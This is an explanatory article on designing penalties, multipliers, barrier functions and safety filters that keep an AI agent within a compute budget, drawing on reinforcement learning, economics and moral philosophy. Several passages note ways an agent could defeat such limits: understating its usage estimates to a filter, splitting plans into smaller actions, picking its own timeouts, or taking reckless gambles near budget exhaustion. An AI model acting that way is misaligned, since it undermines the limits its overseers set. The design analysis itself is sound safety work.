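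The delay before failure can affect the threshold more than anything else. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time while it drives to the far end, but gains 1 per unit of time while it falls off. When the fall lasts one unit of time, the threshold is about 4.4. When it lasts five, their formula gives about 295. They conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalise the earlier one. For a budget, that means penalising the agent when it launches a job it cannot cancel, instead of when the bill arrives.

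The penalty needed also depends on how the reward is designed. In a second example, a simulated satellite has to reach a stable orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for reaching the orbit and holding it, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns 1 unit per step for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty has to be at least 111, because the satellite can also collect that reward on its way to failure. An agent that earns partial credit on a job that is bound to run over budget can also collect reward before it fails, so it needs a larger penalty too.

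### A penalty is good up to the stakes it was computed for

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a simpler bound. They assume that an unsafe action leads to a violation within H steps, and that after the violation the agent loses C on every step. At best, the agent that acts unsafely earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps and then pays C forever, for a discounted total of

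[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).

At worst, an agent that acts safely earns the minimum reward r_min forever, which comes to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe course is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 50, C has to exceed about 193. Since the penalty repeats on every later step, its discounted total at the time of the violation is ten times C, or about 1,930. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the settings in Thomas and colleagues' experiments, a C of about 0.11 is enough, because discounting over 10 steps hardly reduces the penalty.

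The bound is proportional to the rewards, so if they run from 0 to 1,000, C has to exceed about 193,000. Suppose a designer sets C just above 193, and the agent then meets a task that earns 2 units per step, where the only safe option earns nothing. Collecting the reward for fifty steps and then incurring the penalty forever is worth about 10 units in total, so the agent violates the limit. The one-time penalty of 1,000 in the running example fails the same way once s exceeds 20.

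Thomas and colleagues partly address this with an algorithm that recalculates C during training from the highest and lowest rewards so far. This scales the penalty to the rewards the agent has already received, but doesn't protect against the first task that is worth far more.

Massiani and colleagues suggest using the smallest penalty that is large enough, because very large penalties, though harmless in theory, can make exploration poor and the numerical problem badly behaved. They leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network only approximates the value function (the table of best achievable totals), which they assume is exact in their proof. An exact value function can, under further conditions, also serve as a CBF. A designer who can reliably bound the stakes, and whose agent predicts its consumption well, still doesn't need a barrier to keep the agent within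 its budget.

### Unlikely violations and permitted risks

Both results assume that the agent knows where each action leads. Suppose it has 2 hours left and can run a job that normally takes 1 hour but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going over budget. A charge of 1,001 then comes to about 0.1 units on average, so the agent runs the job whenever s is above 0.1. The charge has to exceed 10,000 × s to deter it, or 1,000,000 × s if the chance is one in a million. No finite charge deters every risk of this kind, even with the stakes fixed.

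Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, deal with this by adding an assumption. In their model, an agent decides at each step whether to act alone or ask for oversight, while a human decides whether to trust it or check. Asking and checking each have a cost. They assume that every unsafe pair of policies has at least some probability η of causing a violation. The best pair is then safe if the penalty for a violation exceeds

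(cost of asking + cost of checking)/((1 − γ)η).

A safe pair incurs at most both costs on every step, while an unsafe pair has an expected loss of at least η times the penalty. With both costs at 0.1, as in the grid-world experiment, and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 20/η. That is 40 if unsafe policies fail in at least half of runs, and 20,000 if some fail only once in a thousand runs.

The proof has a gap because it counts each violation at full weight, even though the objective discounts later ones. If the probability η refers to violations within the first T steps, dividing the threshold by γ^T closes this gap. The threshold of Massiani and colleagues includes the same correction for delay.

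An infinite charge would deter all these risks, including many that a designer would happily accept. But a finite penalty is also a poor way to allow a small amount of risk, as Massiani and colleagues show with a two-action example. One action is safe and earns nothing. The other earns a reward but leads to failure. With γ = 0.1 and a discounted risk of at most 0.01, the best policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. Under a penalty p, taking it with probability θ scores

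0.1θ(1 − 0.1p).

If p is below 10, the agent always takes the risky action, and if p is above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every θ scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer θ = 10% to θ = 100%. The robot from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues that had to divide its time between two regions and a corridor has the same problem, because the only weights that give the right policy the top score give every other policy that score too.

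### Why not use a constraint?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that designers should state a non-negotiable requirement as a constraint and use a method that solves the constrained problem. They argue against using a fixed weighted sum, which adds the constrained quantity to the objective with a constant coefficient, such as a penalty of λ per GPU-hour.

A penalty proportional to the limited quantity can fail to make the right answer optimal at any strength. One example is minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The best allowed point is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5. If a penalty of c·sin x replaces the limit, the best point for c below 1 is π/2, which breaks the limit. For c above 1, it is 0, which leaves the whole allowance unused. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, and both still beat π/6.

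A log barrier can solve this problem because its marginal penalty increases closer to the limit. Adding −μ ln(0.5 − sin x) with μ = 0.01 puts the best point at sin x ≈ 0.48, just inside the limit. With μ = 0.1 the best point is x = 0, so a barrier that is too strong also leaves the whole allowance unused.

Ramirez and colleagues also object that coefficients take a lot of computation to tune, because a coefficient sets a trade-off and the designer learns what level it produces only after a full training run. In one example, finding a coefficient that removed about half of a neural network's parameters took seven training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 coefficients they tried came within a percentage point of that target, and the closest one that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy. They also used the same 20 values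 as step sizes in a constrained method, which hit the target with 15 of them, at 84% accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked.

Their last objection is about accountability. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. Anyone can check whether an agent stayed within a constraint of 100 GPU-hours, and raising the constraint to 120 is a visible change.

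None of this contradicts Massiani and colleagues. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt classical penalty methods, which penalize only violations of a limit, and a penalty for passing hour 95 is one of these. A log barrier's formula also includes the budget, so the limit stays visible. But a designer can still weaken the reserve by lowering μ without changing B.

### A price that adjusts itself

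The constrained method that Ramirez and colleagues use as their main illustration is the Lagrange multiplier, a price that adjusts during training. For a budget, the rule after each run is

new λ = λ + step size × (hours used − B),

with a floor of zero. The price rises after a run that goes over budget and falls after one that stays under it.

In the running example, suppose s = 12, λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The agent uses 150 hours whenever λ is below 12, which raises λ by 5, and uses none when λ is above 12, which lowers it by 10. After the first run, λ cycles through 5, 10 and 15, so the agent uses 150 hours, 150 hours and then none. Average use over each cycle is exactly 100 hours, although no run uses 100.

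Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this kind of switching is enough to meet limits on long-run averages. If the price keeps adjusting while the agent works, the averages satisfy the limits with probability 1, and the reward comes close to the best possible when the step size is small. The designer can't stop adjusting the price and keep the current policy, because any single policy may be bad on its own. The researchers therefore train the agent to respond to any price and include the current price in its state. When they instead adjusted the price and the policy together, which is more standard, the policy switched about 8,000 practice runs after the price had crossed the point where it should have.

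Other methods reduce the switching. Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain update does not converge in their cosine problem, but a damped version finds the right answer at every limit they tested. They acknowledge that damping adds settings to tune, and that a model that meets a constraint in training may still break it in use.

For an agent that meets high-stakes tasks, the multiplier's main weakness is that it depends on earlier runs. If s jumps from 12 to 120, the agent goes 50 hours over budget in more than 20 runs in a row before the multiplier is high enough to prevent it. If only one run in a hundred has such high stakes, the multiplier never gets that high, and the agent goes over budget on each of those runs. A multiplier is a good way to find the right penalty for typical work, but it won't keep an unusually valuable run within its budget.

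Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, compared adaptive and fixed weights when training a small model that reads images and text. The training method was GRPO, which generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The "budget" was a limit of 10% on the average harmfulness of the answers to harmful requests, as judged by an automatic scorer. These are the results on new harmful prompts from a single training run of each version:

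| Weight on harm | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2% |
| Adaptive, peaking at 2.0 and settling at 1.42 | 7.6% |
| Fixed at 1.42 | 12.0% |
| Fixed at 2 | 8.1% |

The fixed weight of 1.42 had almost no effect, even though the adaptive run had settled on that value. Fixing the weight at its peak worked about as well as adapting it, but Han found that peak only by running the adaptive method first. Results also varied a lot across three random seeds, with the adaptive budget reducing harmful answers by 4.6, 5.7 and 0.2 percentage points, so a single run at 1.42 is weak evidence that this weight doesn't work.

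With a different scorer, the fixed weight of 2 gave 9.7% harmful answers, and the adaptive version gave 7.1%. The adaptive result came after Han corrected the scorer, which had overstated how often the model refused harmless requests. Before the correction, the adaptive version gave 12.7% harmful answers, because a second multiplier, which adjusts to the measured refusal rate rather than the true one, kept penalizing refusals that were mostly not happening.

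### The price inside a barrier

A log barrier also adjusts its own penalty rate, but it does so within a single run. The rate is the barrier's slope, μ/m, which rises as the agent works until it equals s. With μ = 10, this happens with 50 minutes left if s = 12 and with 5 minutes left if s = 120. The agent never goes over budget while the rate adjusts.

This view also explains why the barrier loses at most μ of task value when returns diminish or stay constant. Let V(x) be the task value of x hours, and let λ = μ/m be the barrier's marginal penalty at the point where the agent stops, with m hours left. Any plan within the budget B leaves B − x at zero or above, so its value is at most V(x) + λ(B − x). When returns don't increase, this bound is largest where the agent stops, because V has slope λ there. At that point the bound equals the agent's task value plus λm, which is μ, so no plan within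 the budget can beat the agent's by more than μ.

*Barrier method* (Vandenberghe, 2013) states the same bound for linear problems, where each limit adds its own μ. For more general problems, *Convex Optimization* (Boyd and Vandenberghe) assumes that the objective and limits are convex and that some plan satisfies every limit with room to spare. A job that needs exactly 100 hours out of a budget of 100 doesn't meet the last condition, and the barrier prevents the agent from ever finishing it.

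One-off prizes break the bound because they make the returns jump. Suppose s = 1, μ = 10, and a prize of 140 units is available only when a millionth of an hour is left before the limit. Going from 10 hours left to that point gains about 150 units but adds 161 to the penalty, so the agent stops with 10 hours left and gives up about 150 units, far more than μ.

Numerical optimisers want this loss to be as small as possible, so they lower μ in stages. Because the best point is hard to find when μ is tiny, they start each search from the previous stage's answer. Vandenberghe's lecture uses Newton's method, which relies on slope and curvature, at each stage. For the GPU agent, four stages of such a schedule look like this:

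| μ | Hours given up are worth | Margin at s = 1 | Margin at s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 units | 10 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1 | 1 unit | 1 hour | 36 seconds |
| 0.1 | 0.1 units | 6 minutes | 3.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 0.01 units | 36 seconds | 0.36 seconds |

An optimiser tries to eliminate the value lost in unspent hours, m × s = μ, and reducing μ necessarily reduces the margin. A designer who copies an optimiser's schedule for reducing μ will end up with an agent that uses nearly the whole budget.

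Moving the wall to 95 hours avoids the conflict, because the agent then keeps 5 hours however far the designer lowers μ.

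## Uncertain costs: what an unbounded penalty does with small risks

So far, the barrier has kept the agent inside its budget because the agent knew what each hour of work would cost. Real jobs hang, retry and run long. Suppose the agent has used 70 of its 100 GPU-hours and is considering a job that normally takes 5 hours but hangs once in a million runs, and then uses 40. Under the log barrier, the expected penalty is

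0.999999 × (penalty with 25 hours left) + 0.000001 × (penalty past the limit).

The penalty past the limit is infinite, so even a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the budget makes the expected penalty infinite. A job with that risk therefore scores minus infinity however much it is worth, and so does every other action with any chance of exceeding the budget.

If the agent can stop without risk, stopping has a finite score and beats every job, so the agent stops with 30 hours unspent. If stopping is also risky because saving its results could hang, every option scores minus infinity, and a job with a one-in-a-billion chance of an overrun ties with one that has a 50% chance. Software that picks the highest score from a list usually returns the first entry in a tie, so the agent's choice would depend on the order of the list.

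An agent that estimates the penalty from simulated runs would instead make inconsistent decisions about the same job. If the job has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the limit and the agent runs 1,000 simulations, it sees no overrun 37% of the time and takes the job. The other 63% of the time, at least one simulation crosses the limit and the agent refuses.

### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", published in 2009, addresses a closely related problem in economics, which is how much a society should pay to avoid a climate catastrophe. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, identifies two conditions behind the theorem. Utility must fall without bound as consumption approaches zero, and the probability of very low consumption must shrink too slowly to compensate (a "fat tail"). The expected loss is then infinite, so ordinary cost-benefit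 analysis no longer works.

In Nordhaus's simplified version, utility is proportional to −c^(1−α), where c is consumption and α, a number above 1, measures aversion to risk. Near zero, the probability density of consumption is proportional to c^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite only if

k + 2 − α > 0.

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5 it is finite, and with α = 3.5 and k = 1 it is not.

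The formula also applies to barriers if the margin takes the place of consumption. The inverse barrier corresponds to α = 2, and the log barrier to the borderline case α = 1, where the utility is a logarithm. Suppose the agent is certain to stay within budget, but its last job could leave any margin between 0 and 10 hours with equal probability, so that k = 0. The expected penalty is then 33 units under the log barrier but infinite under the inverse barrier, even though the agent never crosses the limit. The inverse barrier was much better at deterring the agent from pursuing large prizes, but it more readily stops an agent from acting at all when the agent can't predict how many hours its jobs will use.

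If the agent has any chance of overspending, both barriers give an infinite expected penalty, with or without a fat tail. In the theorem, consumption can approach zero but can't go below it, whereas the agent's usage can exceed 100 GPU-hours.

Fat tails still matter when estimating that probability. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, explains that they arise naturally when people estimate a distribution from limited data. For example, an agent might have 10 hours left for a job whose last five runs averaged 5 hours, with a standard deviation of 1 hour. If the agent treats those two figures as exact and assumes a normal distribution, the chance of an overrun is about 1 in 3.5 million. If it accounts for having estimated them from only five runs, the normal distribution becomes a Student's t-distribution, and the chance rises to about 1 in 190.

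Nordhaus objects that unbounded disutility leads to absurd choices. A society that accepted it would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). He suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely, but not infinitely, bad. The result also disappears if the uncertain quantity has an upper limit, and he argues from ice-core data that warming is unlikely to exceed about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide.

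Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes make no difference to the choice. For example, if two GPU jobs are equally exposed to the same cluster fault, the agent can set aside the scenario in which both break the budget and compare the jobs in all the others.

Weitzman, replying to an earlier version of this critique, accepts that capping utility or cutting off the tail removes the infinity, but says the analysis remains "highly sensitive to the details of the thinning or truncation mechanism". The same problem arises with a budget. With a penalty capped at 10,000 units, the job with five past runs has an expected penalty of 0.003 units under the normal distribution and 52 units under Student's t.

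Other parts of Weitzman's case apply less well to compute budgets. Weitzman argues that climate losses have no meaningful upper limit, but a 10 GPU-hour overrun usually costs about the price of those hours. The infinite penalty in a budget barrier comes from the designer's formula, and the designer can replace it with an estimate of the actual harm. Weitzman also accepts that waiting and correcting course would be sensible if the climate responded quickly, but about 35% of added carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century. An agent, by contrast, can often kill a hung job within seconds of noticing it.

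### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Moral philosophers face the same difficulty with rules that no amount of good can override, such as a ban on punishing innocent people. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three ways to apply such a rule to an act that only might break it:

- Forbid the act if there is any chance of a violation. This rules out almost everything, since almost nothing is certain.
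- Forbid it only if the violation is certain. This rules out almost nothing.
- Forbid it if the probability exceeds a threshold t.

An agent that maximises expected value under a barrier penalty follows the zero-tolerance rule. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls the result the Paralysis Problem.

One way to let the agent act again is to have it compare the probability of a violation first and consider everything else, including the value of the task, only in a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this "implausibly fanatical", because the agent must minimise that probability whatever it has to give up. A GPU agent would choose a job worth 1 unit with a risk of 1 in a million over a job worth 1,000 units with a risk of 1.1 in a million.

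Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate a different problem with thresholds. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a separate group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier. Shooting is permissible if the skier is a murderer but absolutely forbidden if the skier is innocent. Each skier has an independent probability p of being innocent. If p is just below the threshold, shooting either one is allowed. But the probability that at least one is innocent is 2p − p², which can be above the threshold, and then shooting both is forbidden. The verdict would therefore seem to depend on whether the skiers are shot with one bullet or two.

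A budget threshold has the same flaw. If each action may carry at most a 0.1% chance of breaking the budget, an agent may launch two jobs separately when each has a 0.06% chance, but it may not launch both with a single command, because the combined risk is about 0.12%. An agent can therefore take more total risk by dividing its plan into smaller actions.

Huemer rejects applying the threshold to whole sequences of acts. Even a justice system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is at most a thousandth of the threshold will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so the rule would forbid nearly any justice system. Other philosophers have proposed limiting the risk to each person instead of the total risk. Huemer replies that this would favour destroying one of ten cities at random, which exposes each inhabitant to a 10% risk, over taking a 10.1% risk of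 killing one innocent person. Likewise, if ten teams each had a 10% limit on the risk to their own budget, an agent could wipe out the budget of one team chosen at random without breaking any team's limit.

Lee-Stronach proves that the problem affects every rule that judges each act only by its own possible outcomes. No such rule can give a verdict in every case, permit some risks, forbid others, and treat a series of acts the same way as an equivalent single act. Lee-Stronach argues that other absolutist rules can meet all these conditions.

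Huemer's preferred solution is to give the prohibition a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of breaking it counts as p × W. In the GPU example, this means capping the penalty.

### Reckless or timid

A finite penalty can still be extreme. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone who holds a ticket for one more year of life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work, and he keeps repeating the offer. Each swap looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life, with less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

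Beckstead and Thomas call it reckless to accept every swap, because that means giving up something certain for a tiny chance of something enormous. They call it timid to refuse at some point, because that means turning down a vastly larger prize to avoid a slightly lower chance of winning. They show that every way of ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

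The paradox also applies to losses, and that version matters for penalties. A reckless agent accepts a large certain loss to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. A timid agent risks a much larger loss rather than a smaller one that is slightly more likely. An agent that maximises expected value is reckless about losses if they can grow without limit, and timid if they have a maximum.

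The exponential penalty from the earlier comparison of shapes makes the agent too cautious in practice. At 150 GPU-hours, the penalty is about 21 trillion units, so the agent would give up a run worth 100 units to avoid a 5-in-a-trillion chance of using 150 hours.

A flat penalty of 10,000 units for any overrun makes the agent timid. It prefers a 1% chance of going 50 hours over, with an expected penalty of 100 units, to a 1.1% chance of going one minute over, with an expected penalty of 110. Adding 100 units for each hour over the limit corrects this choice, because the expected penalty rises to 150 units for the long overrun and stays at about 110 for the short one. As long as the cluster stops the agent at 150 hours, the total penalty also cannot exceed 15,000 units. On a cloud account with no maximum, the same hourly penalty would make the agent reckless again, although far less so than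 the exponential penalty does.

Another option is to ignore outcomes that are unlikely enough. Beckstead and Thomas explain that the simple version of this rule fails because it depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. If the agent treats each possible length of an overrun, to the second, as a separate outcome, it can ignore an overrun that has a 1% chance of happening. They describe a more careful rule that ignores the best and worst tails of the distribution, except to break ties. With tails of 0.1%, an agent would practically ignore any overrun with a probability below 0.1%, however long it was. They consider this an especially extreme form of timidity.

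### What a cap on the penalty buys

With the penalty capped at P = 10,000 units, a job with a 0.1% chance of an overrun has an expected penalty of 10 units. The agent therefore takes the job if it gains more than 10 units from it. For a 5-hour job, that happens once s is above 2. As the gain increases, so does the risk that the agent will accept:

| Gain from the job | Highest risk of an overrun the agent accepts |
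|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.01% |
| 10 units | 0.1% |
| 100 units | 1% |
| 1,000 units | 10% |
| More than 10,000 units | Any risk, including certainty |

This is another form of override, in which higher stakes buy a higher chance of crossing the limit. Relaxed barriers share this weakness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a way to limit the trade by giving the lower-priority good a maximum total value. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000, no number of lives saved justifies killing someone for certain, but enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10%. Similarly, if a run can't be worth more than 1,000 units, capping the penalty at 10,000 keeps the accepted risk at or below 10%.

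A designer who wants to keep the risk at or below 0.1% has to raise the penalty cap to 1,000,000. A one-in-a-million risk then carries an expected penalty of 1 unit, so the agent refuses a routine job worth half a unit over a risk that hardly anyone would worry about. Overman and Bayati avoided this conflict only by assuming that every unsafe policy fails with at least some minimum probability.

If an overrun really causes 10,000 units of harm, an agent is right to accept a 0.1% chance of one for a gain of 50, because the expected harm is only 10. The cap fails when the agent overestimates its gains, or when the designer meant the limit to hold however valuable the task was.

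### A risk allowance for the whole run

A direct limit on the probability of an overrun does not depend on the stakes, but the designer has to decide what it covers. If each step may carry a risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one overrun in 1,000 independent steps is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

To keep the risk for the whole run at 0.1%, the 1,000 steps can carry an average risk of only about one in a million each.

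The agent doesn't have to divide the risk equally. It can track its remaining risk allowance, r(t), in the same way as its remaining budget. The allowance starts at r(1) = 0.1%, and each step reduces it by that step's probability of an overrun, p(t):

r(t+1) = r(t) − p(t).

The agent may take a step only if p(t) is at most r(t). The sum of the probabilities is an upper limit on the chance of any overrun, even when the steps are not independent, as long as each p(t) accounts for what has already happened. Splitting a plan into smaller actions no longer helps the agent, because the parts use up the same allowance.

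This is the sequence rule that Huemer rejects, but his objections are weaker when applied to a budget. It would be unjust for a defendant's conviction to depend on how many earlier defendants the jury had convicted, but nobody is wronged when an agent refuses a job because its earlier jobs used up the allowance. A run also has a clear start and end. An operator with 1,000 independent runs, each with a 0.1% chance of an overrun, has a 63% chance of at least one overrun but should expect one in total, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

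The allowance holds at any stakes, though a high-stakes agent will use all of it if the extra risk brings any gain. It does not limit the size of an overrun, and it is only as reliable as the estimates of p(t). For example, the job with five past runs would use less than a thousandth of the allowance under the normal distribution but five times the allowance under Student's t.

### Limiting what one step can cost

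The designer can avoid these estimates by making an overrun impossible. Suppose a separate program kills any job that reaches 5 hours. With 10 hours left, even the worst case leaves 5 hours, where the log barrier's penalty is finite. If the job normally takes 1 hour but has a 1% chance of running until the timeout, it adds about 1.1 units to the expected penalty. Without the timeout, any chance of the job using all 10 hours would make the expected penalty infinite. The timeout sets an upper limit on the uncertain quantity, as Nordhaus does, but an engineer can enforce this limit rather than infer it from ice cores.

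The timeout also gives the barrier a margin that doesn't shrink as the stakes rise, which it lacked when costs were certain. The agent can't start a job with a 5-hour timeout when 5 hours or less remain, because the worst case would reach the limit and make the expected penalty infinite. If jobs usually take 1 hour, the agent starts its last one with between 5 and 6 hours left and finishes it with between 4 and 5, however large s is. If the last job runs to its timeout, less than an hour is left. The designer has to set the timeout, because an agent that could choose its own would use shorter ones near the limit and use up most of the margin.

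The limit must cover everything the step can spend, including requests already in progress and hidden reasoning tokens. Some commitments, such as a non-refundable block of cloud time, can't be divided, so the agent has to count their full price before it starts.

### When the run simply ends at exhaustion

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) shows that ending the run when the budget reaches zero can make an agent either more cautious or more reckless than its principal (the person it works for) wants. A designer might do this instead of using a penalty, assuming that the agent will protect the budget to keep earning rewards.

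The setting is a survival bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain payoffs and must stop if its budget runs out. Gains add to the budget and losses reduce it. The agent can't lose more than it has left, so with a budget b and a payoff R, its reward is the larger of R and −b. The principal may have to pay the rest of the loss.

Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10 points, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20, and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The table shows the average payoff of each of the assistant's three possible actions, first with the losses counted in full and then with one round left and a budget of 10.

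| Action | Possible results | Full payoff | Payoff with 10 points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always neutral | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is better for the principal, but the assistant chooses the extreme one because it can't lose more than 10 points.

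If many rounds remained, the same low budget would make the assistant cautious. It would lose all its future rewards if it ran out, so a slightly better chance of survival could be worth more than a higher payoff now. The assistant would therefore ask for more detail until it had built up some satisfaction. With a budget large enough to cover any possible run of losses, it chooses the action with the best average payoff. The agent is therefore most reckless when its budget is small and its task is almost over. A GPU agent under a hard cap is in that position on its last job, when it has little left to lose if the run ends early.

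Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a version of this choice. Each model started with $1 and could take a guaranteed $1 or flip a coin to win or lose $10, and the game ended if it ran out of money. With three rounds, flipping first gives an expected final total of about $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. Three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the coin flip. With ten rounds, or when the prompt told them to answer quickly, all three took the dollar. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result.

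In their model, raising the penalty for the worst outcome from −100 to −1,000,000 makes no difference to an assistant that can lose only 10 points. Their remedy is to increase the reward for outcomes that the risky action can't produce. Here that means rewarding the neutral outcome more, which would push the assistant towards asking for more detail instead of giving the moderate answer that the principal prefers. The remedy requires a safe action whose outcomes don't overlap with those of the risky one, and many tasks have no such action.

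They treat the limit on the agent's losses as fixed, but a designer who scores runs afterwards can remove it by charging the agent for the full overrun on the invoice. In the last round, the assistant would then compare the full payoffs of 1, 7 and 4.5 and give the moderate answer.

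## Control barrier functions: limiting each step instead of pricing it

Under a penalty, the agent still decides how much of the resource to use, and it will accept any finite penalty if the task is worth enough. A control barrier function (CBF) limits how much of the remaining budget the agent may use in one step. The limit is the same whether an hour is worth 1 unit or 1,000.

### The rule

As before, h can be the hours the GPU agent has left. Control theorists call the states where h is at least 0 the safe set. The aim is forward invariance, meaning a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

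An early version of the CBF, as Ames and colleagues recount, effectively required that h never fall. That would be useless for a budget, because the agent could never spend anything. The modern condition lets h fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. While h is large, the agent may use the resource quickly. At h = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so the agent has to stop using it.

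An agent acts in steps, so a discrete version suits it better. Let h(k) be the value of h before step k, and let α(h) be 0.1h. The rule is then

h(k+1) ≥ 0.9·h(k),

so no step may use more than a tenth of what is left. Starting from 100 hours, the agent may use 10 hours in the first step, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. Each step keeps at least 90% of a positive number, so h never reaches zero. After 20 steps at the full allowance, about 12 hours remain.

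To keep a reserve of 20 hours, the designer sets h to the remaining hours minus 20. Then h starts at 80, the first step may use at most 8 hours, and the agent never has fewer than 20 hours left. The table shows how both versions behave for different fractions.

| Largest share of h per step | Largest first step, no reserve | Left after 20 full steps, no reserve | Left after 20 full steps, 20-hour reserve |
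|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 hours | 35.8 hours | 48.7 hours |
| 10% | 10 hours | 12.2 hours | 29.7 hours |
| 20% | 20 hours | 1.2 hours | 20.9 hours |
| 50% | 50 hours | 0.3 seconds | 20 hours |
| 100% | 100 hours | 0 | 20 hours |

The CBF rule is hard to override because it limits each step regardless of the stakes s, instead of adding a penalty that high stakes can outweigh. Under the log barrier, an agent at s = 1,000 stopped with 36 seconds left, because the value of another hour outweighed the penalty.

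High stakes still affect how many steps the agent takes. A high-stakes agent will use its full allowance at every step and keep going, and without a reserve it has less than an hour left after 44 steps. The fraction controls how fast the agent approaches the limit, but only the reserve guarantees a distance from it. If the agent decides what counts as a step, it can speed up by dividing its work into more steps, so the designer should define steps by clock time.

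### The filter

A safety filter enforces the rule. The agent proposes to spend u_nom hours, and the filter finds the nearest permitted amount u by solving

minimise ½(u − u_nom)² subject to h(k) − u ≥ 0.9·h(k).

This is a quadratic program (a problem with a squared objective and linear limits), which computers solve quickly. Here the solution is the smaller of u_nom and 0.1·h(k). With 60 hours left and no reserve, the filter leaves a request for 5 hours unchanged and cuts a request for 15 hours to 6.

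In robotics, u is usually a list of speeds or forces, and the filter changes them as little as it can. A GPU agent's choices are often less flexible. The first 6 hours of a 15-hour job may be useless on their own, so shortening the job to the nearest permitted length isn't necessarily sensible. It makes more sense for the filter to reject the job and request another proposal.

The filter also needs estimates of how much of the resource each job will use. If the agent supplies these estimates, it gains by understating them for valuable jobs, so a job's value can again affect what the filter allows. A separate program should therefore make the estimates.

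### Barriers that go to infinity and barriers that go to zero

The h in this rule is a zeroing barrier, because it reaches zero at the limit. The earlier kind, a reciprocal barrier, goes to infinity there. The usual example is B = 1/h, with the condition

dB/dt ≤ α(h).

The condition only limits how fast B may rise. It never penalizes the agent for the value of B, even though B looks like the inverse barrier penalty. The scale s doesn't appear in this version either.

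Near the limit, a reciprocal barrier can be much stricter than the zeroing rule with α(h) = 0.1h. With B = 1/h and α(h) = c·h, the reciprocal condition limits the spending rate to c·h³. Suppose the designer picks c so that both rules let the agent start at 10 GPU-hours per hour. With 50 GPU-hours left, the zeroing rule allows a rate of 5 and the reciprocal rule allows 1.25. With 10 GPU-hours left, the rates are 1 and 0.01.

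Past the limit, only the zeroing rule applies. Ames and colleagues explain that it drives the system back towards the safe set if noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. This is useful for a car that has drifted too close to the one ahead, but a GPU-hour that has been used can't be recovered. An agent that must keep 20 hours in reserve but has only 17 left has h = −3, and the rule requires h to rise to at least −2.7. Unless the agent can cancel something and recover the hours, no action satisfies the rule, so the designer has to specify what happens then. The obvious choice is to allow only saving and stopping.

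### What the rule needs

Every state in the safe set needs at least one permitted action. Waiting meets this requirement if it uses no budget. But suppose the agent has reserved machines that use half an hour of budget per step even when idle. If no budget is held in reserve and each step may use at most 10% of the remaining budget, even waiting breaks the rule once fewer than 5 hours are left.

Ames and colleagues describe a general remedy for systems that can't stop instantly. The designer first picks a backup manoeuvre, such as braking hard or swerving, and then defines h as the smallest safety margin the system would have at any time if it started the manoeuvre now. Under mild conditions, this h is a valid CBF, and the backup manoeuvre is permitted everywhere in the safe set. For the GPU agent, the backup is to save its work and stop, so h is the number of hours that would remain afterwards.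 If saving takes 2 hours and the agent has 12 left, h is 10. Halfway through saving, the agent has 11 hours left and needs 1 more to finish, so h is still 10 and the rule allows it to continue.

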